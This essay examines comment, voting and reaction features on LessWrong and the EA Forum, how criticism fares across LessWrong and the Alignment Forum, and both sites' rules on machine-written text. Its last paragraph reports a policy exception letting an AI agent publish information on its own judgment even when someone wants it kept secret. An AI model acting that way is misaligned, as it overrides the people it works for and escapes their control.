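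People who wrote long critiques wanted something similar for posts. One group published a post with many criticisms of Conjecture, an alignment company, and said it would love readers to be able to agree or disagree with each claim. The group thought some of its points might be much more controversial than others, but readers could only vote on the post as a whole. In the meantime, it invited readers to post any claim they wanted people to vote on as a separate comment.

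### Side comments

LessWrong's developers first linked criticism to particular passages with side comments, which jimrandomh announced on the site on 24 November 2022. A side comment is an ordinary comment that appears both below the post and in its margin. When a commenter copies text from the post and marks it as a quotation, the software finds the same words in the post and puts a small icon beside that paragraph. Readers can hover over the icon to see the comment, or click to keep it open. Because people had been quoting posts like this for years, many old posts already had side comments when the feature started.

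The quotation has to match the post exactly, including the formatting, except for limited use of ellipses. One user pointed out that the software would therefore miss quotations in which the commenter had fixed a typo or shortened a sentence. If a comment quotes several passages, its icon appears only beside the first. The developers chose this so that people reading a post with a long point-by-point reply would not keep opening the same comment. A critic with five objections is therefore better off writing five comments, and one user expected to start doing that.

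During the test, the margin showed only comments with at least 10 karma, plus any by the post's author, unless readers changed the setting. A newcomer's objection starts at 1 karma, so it would need nine normal upvotes from other newcomers, or a single strong upvote from someone with 10,000 karma. The careful critic's comment, at −2, would appear only below the post. But agreement votes don't count towards the threshold, so an objection can appear beside the sentence it disputes even if most readers disagree with it.

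Side comments could help critics a lot, because people usually read the whole argument before the comments, and some never reach the comments. One user hoped people would use side comments to check citations. Readers could then see, as they reached a claim, whether someone had checked the source and found that it didn't support the claim.

The developers kept side comments closed until readers opened them, because they thought people might otherwise get sidetracked and never finish the post. They also let authors hide all side comments, for instance if they were likely to derail readers. An author could use the same setting to keep criticism out of the margin, though it would still appear below the post. Side comments did not work on phones or narrow screens.

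Side comments still required someone to write the criticism, so they did not help a reader who thought one sentence was wrong but would not comment on it.

### From one thread to every new post

jimrandomh introduced reactions in a single open thread on LessWrong on 24 May 2023, and said the team might extend them, change them substantially or scrap them. Four days later, Ruben Bloom announced the next stage on LessWrong, in a post whose title Bloom later updated to *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*. At first, authors could choose reactions for their own posts, and the team looked for suitable discussions and asked the authors' permission. The team then turned reactions on by default for half of new posts, and soon for all of them. Authors could still turn them off.

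The half-and-half stage could have shown whether people wrote less when they could react instead. One commenter suggested turning reactions on for a random half of new posts and comparing the total amount of text in their discussions. Another was shocked that so few people treated the effect on commenting as something to measure. But Bloom thought new posts and comments came too slowly for an interesting comparison, and wanted data sooner. Forgoing the comparison was understandable for a small team, but it gave up the best chance of answering the main objection to reactions.

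The team then tried inline reactions, which readers attach to a selected passage. Inline reactions first worked only in the comments under Bloom's post. The next trial was in Arnold's June open thread, posted on LessWrong on 6 June. Reactions had gone from a trial in one thread to use on single claims in thirteen days.

### The palette

Readers choose a reaction from a menu called the palette. Each reaction has an icon and a short label, and most have a longer description that appears on hover. LessWrong's list had 63 reactions in late 2026.

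The team meant its choice of labels to influence how people argued, as it had with the January 2022 ballot and its emoji. Bloom favoured reactions that expressed "LessWrong-style conversational moves", and one developer hoped the reactions would give people a sense of what sort of site LessWrong was trying to be. The current palette includes icons for changing one's mind, asking for examples and offering a bet. It also has a thumbs-up, which was missing at first. A participant in the rollout thought the omission was "sort of deliberate" because LessWrong already had upvotes and more specific ways to show support.

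These are the main reactions for someone criticising research, or answering a critic.

| Current label | Nearest label in 2023 | Current description |
|---|---|---|
| Not a crux | The same | "My other beliefs would not change if I had different beliefs about this" |
| That's a crux | None at first | "My other beliefs would be different if I had different beliefs about this" |
| Weak Argument | Locally invalid | "This argument is weak or poorly reasoned" |
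| Already addressed | I already addressed this | "This has been covered earlier in the post or comment thread" |
| Bowing Out | Not planning to respond | "I'm bowing out of this thread at this point. Goodbye for now!" |
| None | I checked, it's false | None |

The two crux reactions are useful in technical disputes. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind about the matter in dispute. Suppose a critic objects that an experiment had no baseline. If the researcher marks the objection "Not a crux", the critic learns that proving the point would not change the researcher's conclusion, and can look for a better objection. If the researcher marks it "That's a crux", it is worth the critic's time to find or run the missing comparison. The critic can't learn this from an agreement vote, because the researcher may agree that the baseline is missing and still think it doesn't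 matter.

Early users put a lot of effort into the tone of the reactions. One found "Obtuse" and "Muddled" unpleasant and suggested "Too Long" and "Unclear" instead. The user also thought the icon for "Not what I meant" implied that the reader had missed the point, when the author might have explained it badly. Another user replied that commenters, especially new ones, are sometimes badly mistaken. The first user still preferred a neutral icon, because it would be enough even in those cases and might do less harm.

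The palette has become gentler in part. "Obtuse" and "Muddled" are gone, and readers can now choose "Difficult to Parse", which is described in terms of the reader's own trouble with the text. Several critical labels end in a question mark, such as "Misunderstands position?" and "Too Combative?". But the palette also includes "Soldier Mindset", for a comment whose author seems to be fighting for a side instead of looking for the truth. Readers who use it are criticizing the author's motives, as they would have been with "seeks conflict" on the 2022 ballot.

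One user also disliked giving every icon an official definition and would have preferred meanings to develop through use. This was already happening, as when another user left the elephant icon to show approval, although it officially meant that the reader had additional questions.

### Public names

Moving the cursor over a reaction shows who left it, whereas the two scores don't identify voters. If a comment has three "Weak Argument" reactions, its author can check whether they came from three strangers or from three colleagues of the researcher the comment criticised.

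Readers get this benefit only if they look at the names. One user noticed that a person can leave several reactions on the same comment, so one hostile reader who leaves three negative reactions can seem to balance three people who leave one positive reaction each. Someone replied that one person could already distort a score with votes, and that readers could take a comment's high karma into account when judging it.

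Users disagreed about whether attaching names to reactions made feedback easier to take. One thought praise from people they respected was far more motivating than high karma, and negative reactions from people they didn't respect hurt less than low karma. Another reported the opposite experience. A third expected named negative reactions to be draining, because they would be hard to ignore and too short to be useful. This person compared the new feature to a bottle of wine on a recovering alcoholic's nightstand, as they already had trouble resisting checking for feedback.

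Showing names can also discourage people from reacting. A junior researcher may be willing to vote anonymously against a senior colleague's argument but not to put their name to a "Weak Argument" reaction. LessWrong users can still vote anonymously on agreement, and can add their names with the "Agreed" and "Disagree" reactions.

One user thought reactions should replace agreement votes, because LessWrong did not need another kind of quick feedback. That would have simplified the page, but people nervous about disagreeing in public would have lost their safest way to express disagreement, apart from the karma vote.

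### Antireactions

Readers can also downvote a reaction that someone else has left. In the 2023 design, a reader hovered over the reaction and clicked a downvote button. If enough people did this to cancel the reaction, its icon disappeared from the comment. The team wanted a defence against abuse, much as downvotes guard against bad comments, and expected people to use it fairly rarely.

One user objected that a reaction is a judgement of the comment, while an antireaction is a judgement of someone else's reaction. An antireaction to "Concrete" means only that the label should not be there, not that the comment is vague. The user preferred to offer opposite labels, so that both could appear when people disagreed, with no way to hide either. Another participant had liked antireactions because they reduced clutter, but changed their mind during the exchange and proposed showing pairs such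 as "clear" and "muddled" side by side.

A developer replied that an earlier design had also given every reaction a positive and a negative end, but that this had limited the choice of reactions too much. The developer agreed that readers should have opposite labels where these made sense, and wanted to keep antireactions as a corrective. The current palette has several opposite pairs, including "Strong Argument" and "Weak Argument".

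Hiding a disputed reaction is worse for critics than showing the dispute. If two readers mark an objection "Strong Argument" and two others vote against that reaction, the objection looks as if nobody reacted to it. The truth score on the 2022 ballot hid disputes in the same way. If readers used opposite labels instead, the critic and later readers would see two people on each side.

### Reacting to one claim

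To leave an inline reaction, a reader selects some text in a comment, clicks the button that appears on the right and chooses from the same palette. The reaction's icon appears at the bottom of the comment with a dotted outline. When a reader hovers over the comment, a dotted line marks the selected passage. Hovering over the icon highlights the passage in green.

A comment might make three claims about an experiment: it tested only one small model, the researchers chose their threshold after seeing the results, and the method will therefore fail on larger models. If most readers accept the first claim, are unsure about the second and reject the third, the comment might get an agreement score of −9, which could persuade later readers that the critic was wrong about everything. With inline reactions, readers can mark the first claim "Agreed", ask for a source for the second and give the third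 a 10% chance of being true, so the critic knows which claim to defend and which to drop.

A later update, which the developer designed mainly for inline use, added nine probability reactions, from "Less than 1% likely" to "99+% likely". The developer thought it might make sense to build a more specialised system if many people used them.

Inline reactions also made some other labels unnecessary. One user had wanted a reaction for arguments that rest on a faulty premise, because neither "Disagree" nor "Locally invalid" seemed right. A reader can now select the premise and mark it "Disagree". Another user had clicked both "Agree" and "Disagree" on a comment they partly accepted, which they admitted was unintuitive. They can now put each reaction on the part it applies to.

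Antireactions were the safeguard against abuse, but the first version did not allow them on inline reactions because the developers had found this much harder to design. Readers could add their names to an inline reaction but not vote against it. An unfair "Weak Argument" on a single sentence would therefore stay there unless the person who left it took it back, and the critic could only answer in writing.

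Inline reactions also worked poorly on long comments. The icon was at the bottom, so a reader could see that someone had reacted to a sentence near the top but not what the reaction was, and scrolling down to the icon moved the sentence off the screen. A user suggested showing the reaction when the cursor was over the underlined text, and the developer agreed. In the meantime, the developer shortened the announcement so that the demonstration would work. Detailed criticism often needs a long comment, so this fault affected the comments for which inline reactions were most useful.

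One user strongly opposed letting readers put anything in the middle of someone else's writing, arguing that nobody should "grab the microphone" before an author has finished. They had stopped reading the publishing site Medium when it started highlighting passages other readers had marked, and said a similar distraction might drive them away from LessWrong. The team called this a very valid concern and said it had worried about side comments for the same reason, but those seemed fine so far. Hiding the dotted lines until the cursor is over the comment is a reasonable compromise, since people can read the comment and then look at the reactions.

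### Between a vote and a comment

A couple of months after the launch, a developer explained that people often complained about anonymous downvotes, and that the team wanted something that took more effort than a downvote but less than a comment. The developer thought people were comparing both votes and reactions with an ideal world where readers wrote them thoughtful replies, which most readers were too busy to do.

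Critics of the feature feared that they would get fewer replies. One user liked LessWrong because it was full of text and people normally wrote in complete sentences. They thought an icon carried very little information and would make the site worse if it replaced even some comments. Another user, who had just noticed the first reaction they had received, "I checked, it's false", agreed that a reply would have been much more useful. But they wondered whether, without reactions, they would have received a reply or just another unexplained downvote.

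As with the "disagree" button, many people who click a reaction would never have replied. But the researcher whose work the critic questioned might well have replied, and if that researcher only reacts instead, the critic loses the most valuable response available.

This is why the reactions for leaving a discussion caused the most argument under Bloom's post. One user thought "Not planning to respond" and "I already addressed this" closed off conversations rudely, like texting "ok" in answer to a long, detailed message. The user argued that people who had written careful responses deserved a presumption of good faith, and that if they seemed to have ignored a point in the post, they had probably misunderstood it or hadn't seen why it was relevant. The user added that readers would downvote careless responses anyway, and the author could ignore them.

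Bloom had hesitated over these labels but included them to see how people would use them. The LessWrong user Wei Dai and others had requested "Not planning to respond" because they disliked it when people left a conversation without saying so. "I already addressed this" was for authors who had worked hard on a post and then faced objections they had already answered in it. The reasoning was that it would be unfair to demand a lot of effort from authors in replying to people who had put in little.

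Others backed the team. One had sometimes needed to say something similar in long threads, when the other person lacked too much background for an explanation to help. Another doubted that downvotes would deal with careless responses, because few people read a very long comment closely enough to vote on it. A third thought that after two people had exchanged several page-long replies, it was fine for one of them to mark the latest reply "Not planning to respond" and move on, since nobody expects a speaker in a face-to-face conversation to spend more than a few minutes on most answers.

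A critic is better off when the other person announces that they are leaving the discussion than when they go silent, because the critic can stop waiting and other readers can see that the objection has gone unanswered. The team later improved the reaction's wording to "Bowing Out", which is closer to saying goodbye. A team member who revised the palette compared leaving a discussion to leaving a dinner party, where guests say goodbye and don't announce that the evening has stopped being worth their time.

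"Already addressed" is harder to defend, because the critic may want to check whether it's true, and the icon doesn't lead to the passage that supposedly contains the answer. One user suggested letting people who left this reaction select that passage, but thought the idea might be too complex to build. A written reply with a link would also direct the critic to it, and would take an author who knows the post well perhaps a minute.

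### No reply button

Another objection was that nobody can reply directly to a reaction. One user therefore thought the palette should contain only personal reactions, such as finding an argument overcomplicated, which the author couldn't reasonably dispute. The user wanted to remove "Wrong", "Strawman" and "Seems Borderline" because a reader who chose one of these was making a claim that the author needed a way to answer.

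One participant proposed treating each reaction as a very short comment, which people could link to and answer like any other. A developer didn't think this was necessary, since authors could comment that they disagreed with some of the reactions, as people already did with surprising votes. Another suggestion was for authors to reply to their own comment and mention the person who had reacted, which would notify that person.

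These methods work, but they are awkward for a newcomer. To answer a one-click "Weak Argument" from a well-known researcher, a critic has to reply publicly to their own comment and address the researcher by name. Many would rather not respond. The developer did find the suggestion about personal reactions interesting, and thought the word "seems" was important if the palette kept a label for false claims.

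### "I checked, it's false"

According to its description, the reaction "I checked, it's false" was for readers who had looked up sources, gathered evidence or gone through the equations. After reactions had been in use for some time, one user estimated that at least a third of the people who left this one were simply disagreeing. The user had seen it on statements of opinion that nobody could have looked up, and often doubted that readers had checked the claims that could be checked.

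The user estimated the share roughly from memory, but the complaint doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Later readers can't tell which of these reactions came from someone who had checked the claim, so even the honest ones lose much of their value. The user also argued that anyone who had checked a claim should write a comment giving the source or the calculation, so that other people could find mistakes in it. A reaction doesn't show any of that work, yet it looks more authoritative than a plain "Disagree".

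By November 2025 the label had disappeared from the palette on LessWrong. In one large revision, the team added 18 reactions and removed 11 that were rarely used, misused, or made redundant by the new ones. Some of those removed had similar problems. "I'd bet this is false" almost never led to a bet, and people mostly used it to disagree more emphatically. "Locally invalid" was for a step in an argument that doesn't follow from the one before. The person revising the palette had the impression that people too often put it on arguments they merely rejected.

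Some users were sorry to lose "Locally invalid". One said that "Weak Argument" was a poor substitute, because a faulty step is sometimes not an argument at all. The team member answered that most arguments on LessWrong concern how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, so an objector usually means that the argument is weak. They were open to bringing the old label back if people learned to use "Weak Argument" when that was what they meant. The team member's view of what objectors mean seems right for debates about strategy, but much alignment research is mathematical. An invalid step in a proof is more serious than a weak argument, and the current palette has no precise label for it.

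The "Elaborate" reaction failed for a different reason. The team member could not recall it ever causing anyone to elaborate, and a user suggested that authors didn't notice it because LessWrong batched reactions with karma changes, while a written reply produced its own notification. If so, a critic who wants an answer is more likely to get one by asking for an explanation in a comment.

### The EA Forum's smaller set

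The EA Forum launched its own reactions in 2023. Its team wanted people to have a richer way to take part in discussions and an easier way to give positive feedback, so it chose a much smaller set of reactions than LessWrong's and merged them with agreement voting.

| | LessWrong | EA Forum at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A separate vote, with strong votes | Part of the reactions, without strong votes |
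| Names on agreement | Hidden, but readers can add a named "Agreed" or "Disagree" | Hidden |
| Names on other reactions | Shown | Shown |
| What readers can react to | A whole comment or a selected passage | A whole comment |

When the team asked for feedback on its plans, one user thought it critical to keep some anonymous way of agreeing and disagreeing. Some people worried that what they wrote on the forum in good faith could harm their careers, and the user expected public agreement to reflect a comment's support less accurately. The final design protected these people by letting readers disagree anonymously with a researcher at an influential organisation, though authors can see who gives thanks and encouragement.

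The smaller set is easier to learn, but it lets critics express less detail. A new EA Forum user described receiving a few negative scores without comment and having no idea what to change. Anonymous disagreement doesn't solve this, and the set had nothing like LessWrong's cruxes or inline reactions. When someone suggested reactions to individual paragraphs, the reply was that the team would have to weigh their value against the clutter.

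In the same update, the EA Forum's team also used a model to identify drafts that looked like criticism and displayed a tip recommending that the writer show the draft to the people concerned before publishing it. The team had come to think that criticism was often more productive when shared this way first. It kept the tip small to avoid deterring useful critical writing.

The EA Forum started replacing its software in the summer of 2026. It had long shared its code with LessWrong, but that code was expensive to run and hard to change, and the forum had less than one full-time engineer. *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) announced new versions of the home page and post pages, which together received over 80% of the site's traffic. The team expected replacing the rest to take another 12 to 18 months.

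The rebuild appears to have kept the forum's voting features. Etherington announced no changes to voting or reactions, and told users that any large unannounced change was "probably unintentional" and that they should report it. In the replies, one user listed agreement votes among the features that made a standard forum package unsuitable. Some less prominent functions broke. Comments briefly appeared in the default order for users who had chosen another one, which Etherington fixed. In August a user reported that they could no longer copy a post from the EA Forum to LessWrong because the login step returned an error.

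## 2025 to 2026: one critical thread seen on both sites

In August 2025 Steven Byrnes published *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He argued that training in economics leads people to misjudge artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do whatever capable people can. Economists learn one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and Byrnes thought neither suited AGI, which he saw as more like a new intelligent species than a new machine. Several readers objected, and the Alignment Forum's *All Comments* feed shows the scores of some of their comments as of 1 September.

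### Four objections and their answers

| Comment | Main point | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cody Rushing | Most of the examples show economists discussing narrow AI, not economics making them worse thinkers | 5 | +2 |
| Addie Foote | Economists and LessWrong users mainly disagree about what AGI will be able to do | 4 | +2 |
| jmh | The post misunderstands how economists treat labour, and does not explain where new demand would come from | 0 | +6 |
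| Byrnes, replying to a fourth critic | He had overdone the "sass", but his critic was too generous to academics | 12 | +18 |

The fourth critic, Sodium, called the post uncharitable and thought that economists, like most academics, were sceptical about superintelligence arriving in the next decade or so. Byrnes said that next time he would write "worse" instead of "dumber", but he rejected the point about timing. He argued that people already plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would already be treating it as a central fact about the world. Sodium accepted this.

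Byrnes answered all four critics, and people shifted their positions in the other exchanges too. Foote agreed that many economists had a blind spot about AGI but doubted that economics was the cause, since most people outside AI had the same one. Byrnes conceded that he might be mistaken about where some economists were coming from. On LessWrong, jmh apologised for an uncharitable first reading but maintained that the complaint was about some economists, not economics. None of these concessions affects the scores on the original objections.

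The comments by Rushing and Foote had no reactions in the feed, while Byrnes's reply to Sodium apparently had two. The karma figures come from the Alignment Forum, so they leave out most of LessWrong's voters.

All four objections appear on both sites, perhaps because the commenters were members, someone promoted the comments, or Byrnes replied from the Alignment Forum, which promotes a comment automatically. The feed doesn't label members, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

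A reader of the Alignment Forum page would therefore have missed little of the criticism. The LessWrong discussion of *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* is longer, but many of the additional comments are friendly or practical. One reader asked for supply and demand graphs, and Byrnes added a basic one. An economist who had supported Byrnes later linked to a longer post on the same theme.

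### A clarification that stayed on LessWrong

A second thread shows a more serious gap. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead pick problems that mattered for safety and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

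Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, objected that this way of choosing research steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He also wrote of AI safety more broadly that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Rohin Shah, whom the team had thanked for his influence on its thinking, answered that some people simply believe incremental work can reduce the risk a lot. He wrote that not everyone thinks we must understand intelligence from first principles "else everyone dies".

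Both comments appear on both sites, each with a later note sending readers to a clarification by Ngo further down the thread. The clarification appears on LessWrong but not on the default Alignment Forum page. A delay in updating the Alignment Forum can't explain its absence, because the notes pointing to it had already appeared there.

In the missing exchange, Ngo apologised for some of his phrasing. He said he had conflated work that isn't trying to solve alignment with engineering work that might solve it. He wanted more of a third kind, scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He did not consider DeepMind's new approach a central example of giving up, though he feared it might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

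Ngo also rejected Shah's summary of his position, that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought people have to attempt something principled to be confident that their work helps. Interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah still thought that engineering work reduced risk substantially on average, and complained that Ngo should have stated this crux at the start. Ngo eventually suggested that each of them had been treating the other's view as more extreme than it was.

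An Alignment Forum reader sees the two extremes but misses most of the correction. The missing comments are by Ngo and Shah, whose work the site recommends to beginners, which is odd for a site built to give researchers a better discussion. The comments are probably missing because the exchange began beneath another LessWrong user's comment, which the Alignment Forum page also lacks. If Ngo and Shah were writing on LessWrong, their replies would not have appeared on the Alignment Forum automatically.

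The page also lacks a comment arguing that people are too quick to dismiss an AI pause as unrealistic, because large political changes often look impossible until support for them suddenly spreads. Ngo's reply, that a rapidly changing world might allow policies nobody has yet imagined, is missing too.

The harsher criticism did reach the Alignment Forum, so the site was not filtering out hostile comments, at least in this thread. One longtime sceptic of interpretability thanked Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, for changing course openly, then blamed the field's earlier enthusiasm on a "genius worship culture". But the site's version of the thread lacked the part of the conversation in which people worked out what they disagreed about.

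Two threads are too few to show how often this happens. Both posts came from established researchers and drew plenty of attention, and Byrnes was unusually willing to answer his critics. A newcomer's objection to an obscure proof might be received differently. The scores come from a single moment, and without matching LessWrong scores we can't tell whether the two groups of voters judged the same objections differently. To estimate the frequency, the sites' operators could randomly sample posts from their shared database and count the critical comments, and the replies to them, that appear only on LessWrong.

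### Reading the two scores together

In August 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had complained about the four-axis ballot in 2022, wrote a comment that received high karma but low agreement (15 and −12 in the AI Alignment Forum feed). He criticised a campaign that accused Google of breaking a promise about AI safety. He argued that Google had not necessarily broken it, and that a public model release was a bad moment to demand information, since most of the risk comes from use inside the company.

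As with Duncan Sabien's +8 and −9, different people may have cast the two kinds of vote, and a couple of strong votes could account for the −12. So the natural reading, that people were glad he had raised the point but thought he was wrong, may be mistaken. A critic who gets scores like these can learn more by checking how many people voted and then looking for a written reply.

jmh's comment shows the reverse, with 0 karma and +6 agreement. Such a comment may be correct but obvious, or correct but rude. jmh had opened by announcing that the first two claims were "a bit off" and that they hadn't read much further, which may have put people off rewarding a point they accepted. But +6 could be one strong vote, and a karma score of 0 can mean that upvotes and downvotes cancelled out or that hardly anyone eligible voted. A comment like this sinks down the page even if most of its readers think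 it is right. Researchers looking for mistakes in their own work should read these comments too.

High scores on both axes are easy to over-read. A few days earlier, the researcher Buck Shlegeris had written that Yudkowsky was badly wrong to think there was only a tiny gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, and had never publicly reckoned with the error. The argument that followed scored like this:

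| Comment | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris makes the accusation | 26 | +17 |
| Adam Scholl questions the evidence and says the original argument was about something else | 17 | +5 |
| Shlegeris replies that Scholl is right and that he had been sloppy | 22 | +6 |
| Yudkowsky says Shlegeris had understood him correctly and need not take anything back | 14 | +4 |

Voters on balance agreed with the accusation, the objection to it, the retraction, and the statement that no retraction was needed. Perhaps different people voted at each stage, or the same people found each comment persuasive as they reached it. The accusation still had the highest agreement after its author had backed away from it, so readers could not tell from the votes how the argument stood.

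### Six ways to respond

| Response | Who can use it | Gives a name? | Changes ranking? | Appears on the Alignment Forum? | Can people answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone with an account on LessWrong; members on the Alignment Forum, and others after review | Yes | Only through the votes it receives | If a member posts it there, or someone promotes or accepts it | Yes |
| Karma vote | LessWrong users; the Alignment Forum counts only members and people with promoted work | No | Yes | As part of the forum's separate score | No |
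| Agreement vote | Logged-in users | No | No | As a score | No |
| Reaction | Logged-in users | Yes | No | Apparently, as a count in the feed | Not directly, though others can vote against it |
| Inline reaction | Logged-in users | Yes | No | Probably, since the sites share their code | Not directly |
| Promotion | Members and administrators | Not in the feed | Not on LessWrong | Yes, this is its purpose | People can answer the promoted comment |

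Karma votes and promotion to the Alignment Forum affect a critic's audience the most, and neither comes with a reason. Someone who thinks an objection deserves attention but can't judge whether it is right should upvote it without casting an agreement vote. A researcher who can judge it helps the critic more by writing a reply and, if they are a member, can check that the whole exchange has reached the Alignment Forum.

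### When a language model writes the criticism

All of these features were designed on the assumption that a person wrote the comment. By 2026 that assumption was no longer safe, and LessWrong revised its rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

Under the old guideline, anyone writing with AI help had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, so a 500-word objection needed at least ten minutes of checking and editing. They also had to verify the claims and avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. The last condition made the guideline a ban in practice. The moderators admitted they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against existing ones. A new user who posted criticism polished with AI was therefore more likely to be turned away than an established user who posted the same text.

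The new rules allow machine-written text if the author puts it in a marked block that names the model. The main distinctions are these:

| How the author used the model | Needs a label? |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the text, even if a person edited it afterwards | Yes |
| A person wrote the text and the model substantially revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote the text and the model lightly edited it | No |
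| The model found the facts or arguments and a person wrote them up in their own words | No |
| The model wrote computer code | No |

A critic who asks a model to find the gap in a proof can thus explain the gap without mentioning the model, but must label any passage that copies the model's wording. In the discussion of the new rules, a moderator was sure that models had done much of the work behind a recent piece of empirical research on the site, and called this "totally fine".

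The moderators drew the line at wording because they treat writing on LessWrong as testimony. They borrowed this idea from an essay which argued that readers care about the thoughts behind a text, and that text from a language model has none. The moderators didn't think one had to accept the claim about machine minds, since it was enough that someone other than the named author had produced the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author may have to admit that they didn't write it and aren't confident at all.

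This is a good standard for criticism. In the Byrnes thread, Foote explained what "coordination problems" meant when Byrnes asked, and Sodium conceded his point about timing. Someone who pasted in an objection they didn't fully understand would struggle to do either, and a researcher may waste hours answering it.

Deciding who meets the standard is harder. Neel Nanda described dictating rough drafts, having Google's Gemini model turn them into prose in his style, and then editing the result. He had written several popular posts with substantial help from a model, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which started the argument between Ngo and Shah. He read the rules as requiring him to label these posts. If he had been right, they would have carried the same label as spam, and he expected readers to take that label as a reason to skip the text.

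The moderators told him that his posts were fine. Their detector had scored all four posts he listed at zero, and they hadn't meant the rules to cover lightly edited dictation. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right test but that people, including many high-karma users, were surprisingly bad at applying it. One participant in the discussion had defended their own dictated drafts as no worse than their normal writing, but later found them "basically useless" for other readers and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

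Authors in doubt can ask the moderators before publishing. That works well for someone the moderators know, like Nanda, but it helps less for a stranger whose natural style resembles a model's. The announcement also doesn't say how the rules apply to a critic who writes in another language and has a model translate, though such a translation would presumably count as more than light editing.

The software now automatically rejects posts by both new and established users if too much of the unlabelled text looks machine-written. The moderators also lowered the score that triggers a rejection. This removes some of the old unfairness, though a new user whose post is mostly labelled blocks is still unlikely to get it approved. The announcement doesn't mention an automatic check for comments. Readers can give a comment the reaction "Smells like LLM", which a critic who wrote every word has no good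 way to disprove.

One moderator wanted stricter rules. In this moderator's view, people who post a text vouch that each statement in it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. The moderator would have made machine-written passages look like quotations, so that someone skimming the page wouldn't mistake them for the author's own argument.

The EA Forum chose what it called the "liberal" option. It requires authors to disclose their use of language models and makes low-quality posts less visible, but lets readers decide whether to read machine-written text. Its team had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

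Neither forum's general rules treat a model as an independent critic. But LessWrong's 2025 policy made one exception, allowing an AI agent to submit its text without a human collaborator if it had information few people know and believed, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. The exception applied even if someone wanted the information kept secret. The 2026 announcement neither repeats nor withdraws it.
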